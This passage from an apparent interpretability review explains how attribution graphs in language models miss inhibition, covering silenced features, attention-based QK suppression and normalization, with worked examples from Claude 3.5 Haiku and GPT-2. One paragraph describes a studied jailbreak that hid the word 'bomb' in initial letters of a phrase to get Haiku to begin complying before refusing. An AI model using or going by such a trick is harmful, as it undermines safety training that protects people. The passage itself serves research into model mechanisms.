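The model also hallucinated without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it apologised and did not name one. No "known answer" features were active on the Batson prompt. On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.

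The researchers tested this account by changing the activations of these features in the model itself:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise the "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives uncertain replies, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
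| Jordan's sport | Raise the "unknown name" features | The model still does not refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Raise the "known answer" features | The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weaken, and the model makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress the "known answer" and "known entity" features | The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features strengthen, and the model eventually refuses |

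Most of these results support the proposed circuit. The third fits less well, perhaps only because the "known answer" features were still suppressing refusal directly. A more general problem is that the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

The Karpathy example suggests an explanation for some hallucinations. The model recognises a name, which suppresses its default refusal even though it lacks the requested fact. It then produces something plausible, in this case a famous paper from Karpathy's field. If this is right, the circuit that estimates whether the model has the answer may be separate from the one that retrieves it, so their outputs can conflict. The evidence comes from a single natural hallucination, and Lindsey and colleagues leave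 open how the model determines whether it has the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues credit earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities and showed that changing these features could cause refusals and hallucinations. The Haiku study adds an account of how such features connect, including the inhibition that turns off the default refusal.

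### Comparing two prompts

The Haiku study also provides a method for finding silenced features. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one important respect, lists the features that are active on at least one of them, and examines those features on both. Ameisen and colleagues call such prompts *contrastive pairs* and expect them to be key to many circuit analyses.

Finding a feature that is active on one prompt and inactive on the other is not enough to show inhibition, because the feature may simply have lost its excitation. For the target in the running example, with its threshold of 1.0, the two cases could look like this:

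| Prompt | Positive inputs | Negative inputs | Preactivation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt | +4.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Prompt with strong inhibition | +4.0 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prompt with little excitation | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The second and third prompts give the same preactivation, so the researcher has to look at the separate inputs to tell them apart. Both changes can also happen together. In the Haiku circuit, "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features directly and also inhibit the "unknown name" features that would otherwise excite them.

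Lindsey and colleagues describe another case in which a lack of excitation is the more likely explanation. They studied a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before refusing. The graphs did not show why it had not refused as soon as the word appeared.

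In the graph for a direct request, features for making a bomb helped activate the refusal features. In the jailbreak, features for the word "bomb" were active once the model had spelled it out, but those for making a bomb were not yet active. When the researchers activated one of the bomb-making features at ten times its later level, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately, provided its attention patterns were free to change. Activating more general features for the word raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The refusal features were probably inactive because they lacked an excitatory input, so there is no need to assume that anything suppressed them.

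The choice of the second prompt also limits what a comparison can find. If Lindsey and colleagues had paired Michael Jordan with another famous athlete, the "can't answer" features would probably have been weak or inactive on both prompts, and the comparison would not have revealed them. Choosing a contrastive pair therefore still requires a hypothesis, though it can be less specific than a guess about which feature was silenced.

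*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that groups features into supernodes and compares graphs for different entities. It defines a *scaffold* as the features that appear in both graphs with the same supernode assignment, and measures their share of the total influence. The scaffold helps identify what two computations have in common, but a feature silenced for one entity is missing from that entity's graph, so it is never part of the scaffold. The features outside the scaffold could serve as a list of candidates for silenced features, but many would just be specific to one entity, such as basketball features for Jordan.

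### Searching without a second prompt

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features "one ablation away" from being active. A researcher would set each active feature to zero in turn and record which inactive features rise above their thresholds. In the running example, removing the source of the −3.2 raises the target's preactivation from 0.8 to 4.0, so the search would find both the target and its inhibitor.

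For direct inhibition, this search can be done with attention and normalization frozen by carrying each active feature's output forward through the model and applying the encoder vectors of all later features to the result. This gives the active feature's edges to all of them, active or not, without a separate backward pass for every inactive feature. A 20-token prompt with 88 active features per token would need 1,760 of these forward passes. The search would still take a lot of compute because each pass has to apply a very large encoder, but the number of passes depends on the number of active features instead of the millions of inactive ones.

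A more basic problem is redundancy. If two inhibitors each contribute −3.2 to the target, its preactivation is −2.4. Removing either one raises it to 0.8, which is still below the threshold, so a search that ablates one feature at a time misses both. This could easily happen, since Lindsey and colleagues found several "known answer" and "known entity" features acting on the same targets. Testing every pair would catch this example, but 1,760 features form more than 1.5 million pairs, and larger groups would need even more tests.

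The search would also find features that an ablation activates but that have almost no effect on the output, so the researcher would need to estimate each newly active feature's downstream effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention a related complication for their own ablation experiments, where inactive components might become active in response to an ablation and dampen its effect.

Another way to recognise a silenced feature is to look for strong excitation and strong inhibition at the same time. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for image classifiers. It first considered the images that push a unit's preactivation as low as possible, but the units' ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the network gains nothing from making a value very negative. These images were also hard to make sense of. For units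 in the first layer of InceptionV1, people in an experiment could learn to predict these lowest-preactivation images from the images that excite the unit most, but they could not do so for units in later layers.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same unit. For each image, they multiplied the activations in an earlier layer by their gradients for the unit, then summed the positive and negative products separately. They selected images where both totals were large in magnitude but the unit's preactivation was just below zero, so the unit would have been active without its negative inputs. For one curve-detecting unit, for example, some images contained a curve that excited it in one place and a curve that inhibited it in another.

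One could apply the same idea to transcoders by calculating $E_t$ and $I_t$ for inactive features and looking for those where both are large. The silenced target in the running example has $E_t = 4.0$ and $I_t = 3.2$, while a feature with nothing to respond to would have a much lower $E_t$. With transcoder edges, the two sums would be exact for the frozen model, whereas Hamblin and colleagues had to use a gradient approximation.

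A feature can also be silenced without any negative input. Hamblin and colleagues mention activation functions that keep only the largest values as one possible cause. Top-K transcoders work this way, so they can turn off a feature with a preactivation of 4.0 because enough other features have higher values. Adding the feature to the graph by hand would not reveal an inhibitory edge, because none exists. The competition might not exist in the original model, since it comes from the transcoder's design.

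The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues lists how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question. It says that attribution graphs explain why a model behaved as it did on a prompt, but not why it didn't behave differently. More recent papers still build graphs from active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses circuit-tracer with a limit of 100,000 active feature nodes per graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies Gemma-3-4b-it, defines the nodes as token embeddings, active features and output logits. It also freezes the features' ReLUs, so the set of active features is fixed. In the resulting linear model, a silenced feature would stay silent even if a researcher removed its inhibitor.

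### Scores that average over many prompts

Studying many prompts at once might seem to solve the problem. A feature that is silent on one prompt may be active on another, and the virtual weight between two features exists whether or not either is active. For a source feature $i$ and a later target feature $j$, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$V_{ij} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} W_{dec,i}^{\ell_i\to\ell},\; W_{enc,j}^{\ell_j} \right\rangle$$

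The sum is over what the source writes at each layer before the target's, and the angle brackets mean the dot product with the target's encoder vector.

Virtual weights connect far too many features. Millions of features share a residual stream with many fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and almost every pair has some weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call a weight *interference* if it has no effect when the model processes real text, for example because the two features are never active together. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

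They tried to remove interference by taking into account how often features are active together. The *expected residual attribution*, or ERA, is the average contribution of a source to a target through the residual stream alone, counting only the tokens where the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is the *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

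$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

For the game feature, ranking by TWERA filtered out many of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee. Both scores are zero for a source and target that are never active together. This removes much of the interference, but it also removes every source that completely silences its target whenever it is active.

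Take a dataset of four tokens. On each of them, a target with a threshold of 1.0 receives +4.0 from other features. A strong suppressor has a virtual weight of −2.0 and a weak one has a virtual weight of −0.5:

| Token | Strong suppressor's activation | Weak suppressor's activation | Target's preactivation | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
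| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak suppressor and the target are both active on token 2. The weak suppressor's ERA is (2.0/4) × (−0.5) = −0.25. For TWERA, the average product of the two activations is 6.0/4 = 1.5 and the target's average activation is 7.0/4 = 1.75, so the score is (1.5/1.75) × (−0.5), or about −0.43. The strong suppressor is never active when the target is, so both its scores are zero, even though it lowers the target's preactivation by an average of 2.0 across the four tokens, compared with 0.25 for the weak suppressor.

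The strong suppressor would get a larger negative score if it suppressed the target less. If its activation on token 3 were only 1.4, its contribution would be −2.8, and the target would be active at 1.2. The ERA would then be (1.4/4) × (−2.0) = −0.7, nearly three times the weak suppressor's score.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA does not handle inhibition well. Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA weights to search for features upstream of a general "harmful request" feature in Haiku, and found many features for specific kinds of harm. This search would have given a score of zero to any feature that always switched off the "harmful request" feature, even though such a feature could be very important for understanding why a model fails to refuse.

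### Telling suppression from interference

Ameisen and colleagues checked how common unused virtual weights are in the 18-layer model. They sampled 1,000 features, spread equally across layers, from those that were active on addition prompts and appeared in the pruned graphs. They computed the virtual weight of every input and output connection of these features, and recorded whether the two connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data. They then compared the distribution of all the weights with the distribution for pairs that were active together at least once.

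Most weights were small, and most of the smallest were unused. In many of the weight ranges, fewer than 10% of the weights belonged to pairs of features that were ever active together. The two distributions also differed clearly at large negative weights. We would expect this from strong suppressors, because a large negative weight can keep its target inactive whenever its source is active.

It is also what one would expect from interference. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused. A positive weight cannot prevent two features from being active together, so these weights appear to have no use despite their size. Ameisen and colleagues note that their sample may have missed tokens where some of the weights matter, and treat the result as suggestive. But if large positive weights can be interference, so can large negative ones.

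Counting how many more of the large negative weights than of the large positive ones are unused would probably overestimate the amount of real suppression. A positive weight can activate a feature by mistake, which creates pressure to reduce the weight during training. There is less pressure to remove a negative weight onto a feature that would have been inactive anyway, because it does no harm. Negative interference may therefore be more common than positive interference even if none of it is useful to the model.

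A better test would use the target's preactivation on tokens where it is inactive. One could subtract the source's contribution and count how often the target would have been active without it:

$$h_j \le \theta_j \quad\text{and}\quad h_j - a_iV_{ij} > \theta_j$$

This is true for the strong suppressor in the four-token example on tokens 3 and 4, where the target's preactivation would rise from zero to 4.0. It would never be true for a source whose target never receives excitation. This criterion applies the "one ablation away" idea to a whole dataset, and it would miss redundant suppressors for the same reason.

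Even a pair that passes this test may not be part of a meaningful circuit, because one kind of interference can cancel another. Hamblin and colleagues showed this in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, the inputs had to share them, and an input could both excite and inhibit unrelated outputs. The inhibition helped by cancelling excitation caused by the sharing, but it didn't represent any relation between the inputs and those outputs.

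InceptionV1 showed signs of the same problem. In deeper layers, different units tended to share some of their most tense images, although the images that excited them most were almost all different. If the inhibition had been specific to what each unit detects, the tense images should have differed more. Transcoders are meant to separate concepts that share neurons, which should help, but their features still overlap in the residual stream.

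Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the features to a narrow domain. They gave Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them, and found that most of the virtual weights between those features were interpretable. This approach selects features individually instead of selecting pairs that are active together, so it can keep both a suppressor and its target even if they are never active on the same problem. But addition is unusually easy to study this way, because one can run every problem and see exactly when each feature is active. The "can't answer" features would be much harder to study, because no one can list every question that a model might be unable to answer.

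## Inhibition that works by moving attention

Inhibition can also be missing from an attribution graph when every feature involved is active. A target receives input from other tokens only through attention heads, so a feature can lower the target by changing where a head attends. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it has no edge for this effect.

### Inhibition through OV and through QK

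An attention head computes a *query* vector at the position it writes to and a *key* vector at each position it could read from. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one.

In OV inhibition, the head copies information that pushes the target down. The feature that supplied this information gets a negative edge to the target, as with any other inhibitor. In QK inhibition, a feature changes the attention scores so that the head copies less information that would have pushed the target up.

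Suppose a head at the target's position chooses between two earlier tokens, A and B. With the head's full attention, a feature on A would add 4.0 to the target's preactivation, while nothing on B affects the target. The two tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5 and the target receives 2.0. Now a feature at the target's own position, on the query side, lowers A's score by 2. The weight on A becomes

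$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.119$$

and the target receives about 0.48. An OV inhibitor with an edge of −1.52 would have had the same effect, but the graphs would look different:

| Case | Edge from the feature on A | Edge from the inhibitor | Target receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inhibition | +2.0 | None | 2.0 |
| OV inhibition | +2.0 | −1.52 | 0.48 |
| QK inhibition | +0.48 | None | 0.48 |

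With QK inhibition, the graph contains a small positive edge from A but no edge representing the 1.52 that the target lost. The edges still add up to the target's preactivation, so a researcher can't detect the missing inhibition by checking the sum. The query-side feature might have an edge to the target for another reason, such as a residual stream path, but that edge's weight would not include the effect on attention.

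QK effects can also change the size of a visible negative edge. If full attention to B would contribute −1.0 to the target, the edge from B grows from −0.5 to −0.88 when attention moves from A to B. The graph attributes all of this inhibition to B, although the query-side feature caused the increase.

It is hard to tell from a graph how often inhibition works this way. In the graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" acronym, the word "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which would hide both its excitatory and inhibitory effects.

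### Competition between tokens

A feature can reduce the attention on A without touching A's score. With two tokens, the weight on A is

$$\alpha_A = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_B-s_A}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Only their difference matters. Raising B's score by 2 also reduces the weight on A to 0.119, and so does raising A's score by 1 and B's by 3. In that last case, the feature makes a positive contribution to A's score and still reduces the attention that A gets.

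With more tokens, a single competing token has less effect. If a head divides its attention equally among ten tokens, each has a weight of 0.1. Lowering A's score by 2 cuts its weight to about 0.015, but raising one other token's score by 2 cuts A's weight only to about 0.061.

For small changes, one can estimate the effect on the target directly. Let $u_i$ be what token $i$ would contribute to the target with the head's full attention, and let $\bar u = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$ be what the head contributes now. If a feature changes each score by $\Delta s_i$, the target's preactivation changes by approximately

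$$\Delta h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,(u_i-\bar u)\,\Delta s_i$$

The feature inhibits the target if it moves attention from tokens that contribute more than the head's current average to tokens that contribute less. Whether it does so depends on the scores of all the tokens and on what the head copies from each. No single pair of nodes determines the sign of the effect, so QK inhibition is harder to draw than OV inhibition. The formula is also only a local estimate. For the example with A and B, it gives −2.0, while the true change is −1.52.

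The competing token doesn't have to carry anything useful. Many heads attend heavily to a marker at the start of the text, a behaviour called an *attention sink*. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) examined heads in GPT-2 that copy names to the output. On ten prompts, the vector these heads copied from the start marker had an average cosine similarity of 0.08 with their total output, compared with 0.93 for the vector copied from the correct name. A feature that raised the marker's attention score could therefore weaken whatever else such a head copies while adding little to the head's output.

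### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for explaining attention scores, which they call *QK attributions*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that the vector at every position becomes a sum of features plus a bias and an error. The score for a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is then a sum over pairs:

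$$s_{qk} = \mathbf{x}_q^T W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\,b_j\;\mathbf{v}_i^T W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the features' decoder vectors. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In models that use rotary position embeddings, this matrix also depends on the tokens' positions, so part of the score can come from position instead of features.

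A term is negative when $\mathbf{v}_i^T W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j$ is negative. In the example with A and B, if the query-side feature has an activation of 2.0, a feature on A has an activation of 1.0, and their weight through $W_{QK}$ is −1.0, then their term is −2, which is the reduction in A's score. The term is zero if either feature is inactive, so the query-side feature suppresses attention only to tokens where the matching key-side feature is active.

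QK inhibition therefore involves at least three features: one on the query side, one on the key side and the target. The feature whose information fails to reach the target may be a fourth, on the same token as the key-side feature. An ordinary edge connects only two nodes, so it can't represent this, even with the right sign.

### Finding the head behind an edge

A QK attribution explains one head's score, so a researcher first needs to know which heads carried a given edge. This is difficult with transcoders, cross-layer or not, because the number of possible paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. If there are 12 heads per layer and 5 layers to cross, a path has 13 options at each layer (any one head, or none). That makes 13⁵, or 371,293, combinations, without counting the different tokens a path can pass through.

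Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by connecting only features in adjacent layers. Each edge then has three parts, which go through the attention layer, the MLP and the residual stream. The attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t\left(\mathbf{v}_t^T\,O_h V_h\,\mathbf{v}_s\right)\alpha_h(p_s,p_t)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, $O_hV_h$ is the OV matrix of head $h$, and $\alpha_h(p_s,p_t)$ is its attention weight between their positions. Each head's term is its *head loading*. Because activations and attention weights are not negative, a negative head loading has to come from the OV matrix. Head loadings can therefore identify which head carries an instance of OV inhibition, including when another head's positive contribution hides it in the total.

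The head loading alone doesn't reveal QK inhibition. In the example, the loading for the edge from A would be positive but small. A researcher who looked up the QK attributions for A would find the term of −2, but researchers normally start from the strongest edges, and QK inhibition weakens an edge. If the target becomes inactive, $a_t$ is zero, so all its head loadings are zero too.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku checks the colour of a banana

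Kamath and colleagues' clearest example of negative QK terms comes from asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

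Tracing back from "Yes" in the yellow prompt led to features for correct answers, then to a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" in the red prompt led to features for false statements, then to a feature for discordant statements. The plausible-properties feature was active only in the yellow prompt, and the discordant-statements feature only in the red one. Yet both received strong input from similar features on the word "banana", including quite general noun features. These source features did not explain why the answers were opposite.

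The difference was in the heads that carried the edges. *Concordance heads* carried them in the yellow prompt, and *discordance heads* did so in the red prompt. QK attributions showed that the heads responded to the combination of the colour, on the query side, and the banana features, on the key side:

| Pair of features | Contribution to the score of concordance heads | Contribution to the score of discordance heads |
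|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Positive | Negative |
| Red and banana | Negative | Positive |

When the colour fits, the concordance heads attend to "banana" and their OV circuits turn the information there into the plausible-properties feature. When it doesn't, the discordance heads attend to the same word and produce the discordant-statements feature. More generally, interactions between features tended to be positive in the QK matrices of concordance heads and negative in those of discordance heads.

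An attribution graph that holds attention fixed would be misleading about the red prompt. The plausible-properties feature is inactive there, so by default it has no node. If a researcher adds it by hand and compares its inputs with those from the yellow prompt, the input from "banana" through the concordance heads should be much smaller. The red feature helped cause this difference by lowering those heads' attention to "banana", but in the graph it would look like an ordinary lack of excitation, which the previous section contrasted with inhibition. Comparing the inputs of a silenced feature can therefore rule out strong OV inhibition, but not QK inhibition.

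To test their account on the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one red feature and weakened one yellow feature in the query-side input of both groups of heads. Even moderate changes to the features made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

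This is good evidence that the colour controls the answer through attention, but weaker evidence that the negative terms in particular are important. The intervention both removed the positive yellow–banana term from the concordance heads and added the negative red–banana term, and losing the positive term alone might have stopped the heads from attending. Adding the red feature without weakening the yellow one would separate the two effects.

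Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". On the token "23", features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interact with the feature for the second number in the sum. When that number is 5, the interaction raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and when it is 6, the effects reverse.

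### What researchers still have to find by hand

QK attributions explain scores, but a head's attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each token it might attend to, and 200,000 for a query that can attend to 20 tokens. Sorting the pairs by size doesn't identify the important ones, because a large negative term matters little if the token would have received little or no attention without it.

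The method also loses one of the main advantages of transcoders, which is that attribution through the MLPs is linear. Its graphs use residual-stream autoencoders, so an edge may pass through the original model's MLP neurons. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions can be hard to interpret or specific to one prompt. Even the sign of an edge can be wrong, as with other gradient estimates that pass through MLP neurons. The researchers accepted this because the alternatives they tried built up larger reconstruction errors across layers, so error nodes dominated the attributions.

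Other heads can also hide the effect of a change in attention. In a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". To disrupt this, the researchers had to change the key-side features in roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads start attending to it instead. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many heads. QK inhibition in one head may therefore affect the output less than one would expect from its attention pattern.

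In *HeadVis*, a study of individual heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) have since found QK suppression in the model's weights. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one was not. In 98% of them, a middle-layer head in Haiku attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city.

The researchers then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average from each. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and was almost zero for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the similarity between countries and their own cities is positive (0.17), so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign. The foreign city seems to get the most attention mainly because the head lowers the scores of the other four. Looking only for positive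 terms between the country and the foreign city would miss this.

The head was harder to understand on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written Zambia-related features onto the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, which fits the idea that the head avoids matching items. But when they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so much of the drop from 0.87 has some other cause.

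Luger and colleagues also acknowledge that they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any competition between keys. For example, a head might attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise. It could do this by giving the preferred kind higher scores. The less preferred token would then lose most of its attention whenever the preferred one appeared, even if its own score contained no negative terms.

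### Replacing attention layers with interpretable units

Another approach applies the idea of transcoders to attention. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe *multi-token transcoders*, whose features read from one token and write to another. Each feature moves its activation using a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and the weights in the combination can be negative. In an 18-layer model, the researchers often found features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, so the content of one token can cancel that of the other. They are not sure what these features are for, but suggest that they may detect changes from token to token, as an edge detector does in an image.

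These negative weights represent inhibition in the information a feature gathers from different tokens. They do not explain why the model attended to those tokens, because multi-token transcoders use the original model's attention patterns. Sparse autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues found that combining these autoencoders with CLTs helped locate the layers and positions where attention-mediated steps occur, but did not explain how attention patterns form.

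They also tried to learn query and key features in matched pairs, whose summed scores would reproduce a head's attention pattern. With the simplest kind of pair, they could not match the patterns accurately while keeping few features active. About a thousand features for *induction*, the copying of what followed an earlier occurrence of similar text, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. When they trained on several heads without restricting the signs of the scores, about half of the remaining features contributed negative scores and half contributed positive ones, and these cancelled out. A negative score in a learned decomposition therefore does not by itself show that the model suppresses attention to anything.

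*Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa) also learns new attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. The version for Pythia-160M has about 6,000 heads per layer, with 64 active on each token. One head reproduces *copy suppression*, a known behaviour in which a head attends to a name that has already appeared and lowers the chance of repeating it.

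Copy suppression uses the OV circuit to lower the name's logit, so an ordinary attribution graph could already show it as a negative edge from the earlier name to that logit. Lorsa adds a separate node for the suppressing head. This learned head may not correspond to a single head in the model, since He et al. found that about 25% of their learned heads were spread across several original heads. Luger et al. point out that methods like Lorsa split behaviours that need many output directions, such as copying, into many learned heads. A general rule against repeating names would probably be split up too.

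OpenMOSS introduced *Complete Replacement Models*, which combine Lorsa with transcoders, in February 2026, according to the release notes of its software library *Llamascopium*. The attention nodes in Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B come from these models. For each attention node, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, individually and in pairs.

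Such a node could reveal part of the inhibition in the example with A and B, because its activation would fall from 2.0 to 0.48 and its QK contributors could include the feature responsible. But if the contributors are ranked by signed value instead of magnitude, the negative ones would be at the bottom of the list. The version of Lorsa by He and colleagues also keeps only the heads with the largest activations, so strong QK inhibition could remove the node and its list of contributors altogether. Any explanation would also be about Lorsa's learned QK circuits, which are not simply copies of the original ones.

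In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the language model itself. They gave each connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to keep as few gates open as possible without a substantial loss in performance. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. When they combined the sparse models with CLTs, far fewer components contributed to each edge, which made the responsible heads easier to identify.

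The gates also change how inhibition works. They multiply the attention weights after the softmax, so closing a gate removes a token's contribution without shifting its attention to other tokens. This could make some QK inhibition easier to find, because a closed gate is unambiguous. But the extra training may have replaced the original model's mechanism with a simpler one, so findings from the sparse model would still need testing in the original.

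### Tracing attention in the original model

Two methods from 2026 trace attention without training a replacement. Both use a standard test called *indirect object identification*, where a model reads text such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should continue with "Alice". Earlier work on GPT-2 found heads that copy names to the output and others, called *S-inhibition heads*, that suppress the repeated name. Chen and colleagues describe how the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the copying heads, which makes their effect a well-studied example of QK inhibition.

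*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ACC++. For a token that a head attends to, it splits the earlier components' outputs into *signals*, each along one direction of the head's QK matrix. It then removes the most important signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. After each removal it recalculates the weight from the scores of all tokens, so a signal counts only if it raises the attended token's score relative to the other tokens' scores.

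This accounts for the competition that individual QK terms leave out. In the example with A and B, ACC++ could start from B, which has a weight of 0.881 after the inhibition. Removing the signal that lowers A's score would reduce B's weight to 0.5, so the method could identify a suppressor of A as a cause of attention to B. It wouldn't start from A, because the head barely attends to A. An analyst would still have to work out the loss to the target from what the head would have copied.

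Franco and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 with the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 6 in layer 8 writes a signal with the same meaning onto the final "to", which leads a later head to attend to "Kelly" and copy the name. The researchers call this suppression of "Jack", although the signal works by matching "Kelly". When the correct name comes first in the sentence, the later head receives different signals, so it can take part in different forms of suppression on different prompts.

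ACC++ needs only one forward pass but does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. The quality of its automatic labels also varies between models. By the researchers' statistical criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, assigns signed credit to each token by working backwards through the model. At every attention head, it can pass credit through the queries, keys and values, so it covers both which tokens the head attends to and what information it copies from them. The researchers tested whether UNPACK would detect the suppression of a repeated name. They measured how much each occurrence of the name supported it over the correct answer, as a percentage of all positive credit.

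In GPT-2, the first occurrence received +22.2 credit and the second only +7.3. In control prompts with three different names, the last name received +23.9 for its own prediction, so the low credit for the second occurrence seems to come from the repetition. When UNPACK passed credit through the keys alone, the gap between the two occurrences fell from 14.9 to 7.3 points. This suggests that much of the suppression goes through the queries or the values, though the test doesn't measure how much goes through each.

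The result in GPT-2 is positive but lower than expected, so the suppression is visible only in comparison with the first occurrence or the control prompts. In three of five Pythia models, the second occurrence received negative credit, as low as −39.6 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK only on this task. They also gave queries, keys and values equal shares of the credit, so the size of a negative score depends partly on that choice. Since the method describes a single forward pass, it can't show how the output would change without the suppression.

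## Inhibition that works through normalization

A feature can also suppress others by making the residual stream larger, which raises the normalization denominator. The graph holds this denominator fixed, as it does attention, so it has no edge for this effect.

### Subtraction and division

Most language models normalize with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from every coordinate and divides by the standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both denominators are proportional to the vector's length (for LayerNorm, the length after the subtraction). Learned weights then rescale each coordinate. The examples below only divide by the length.

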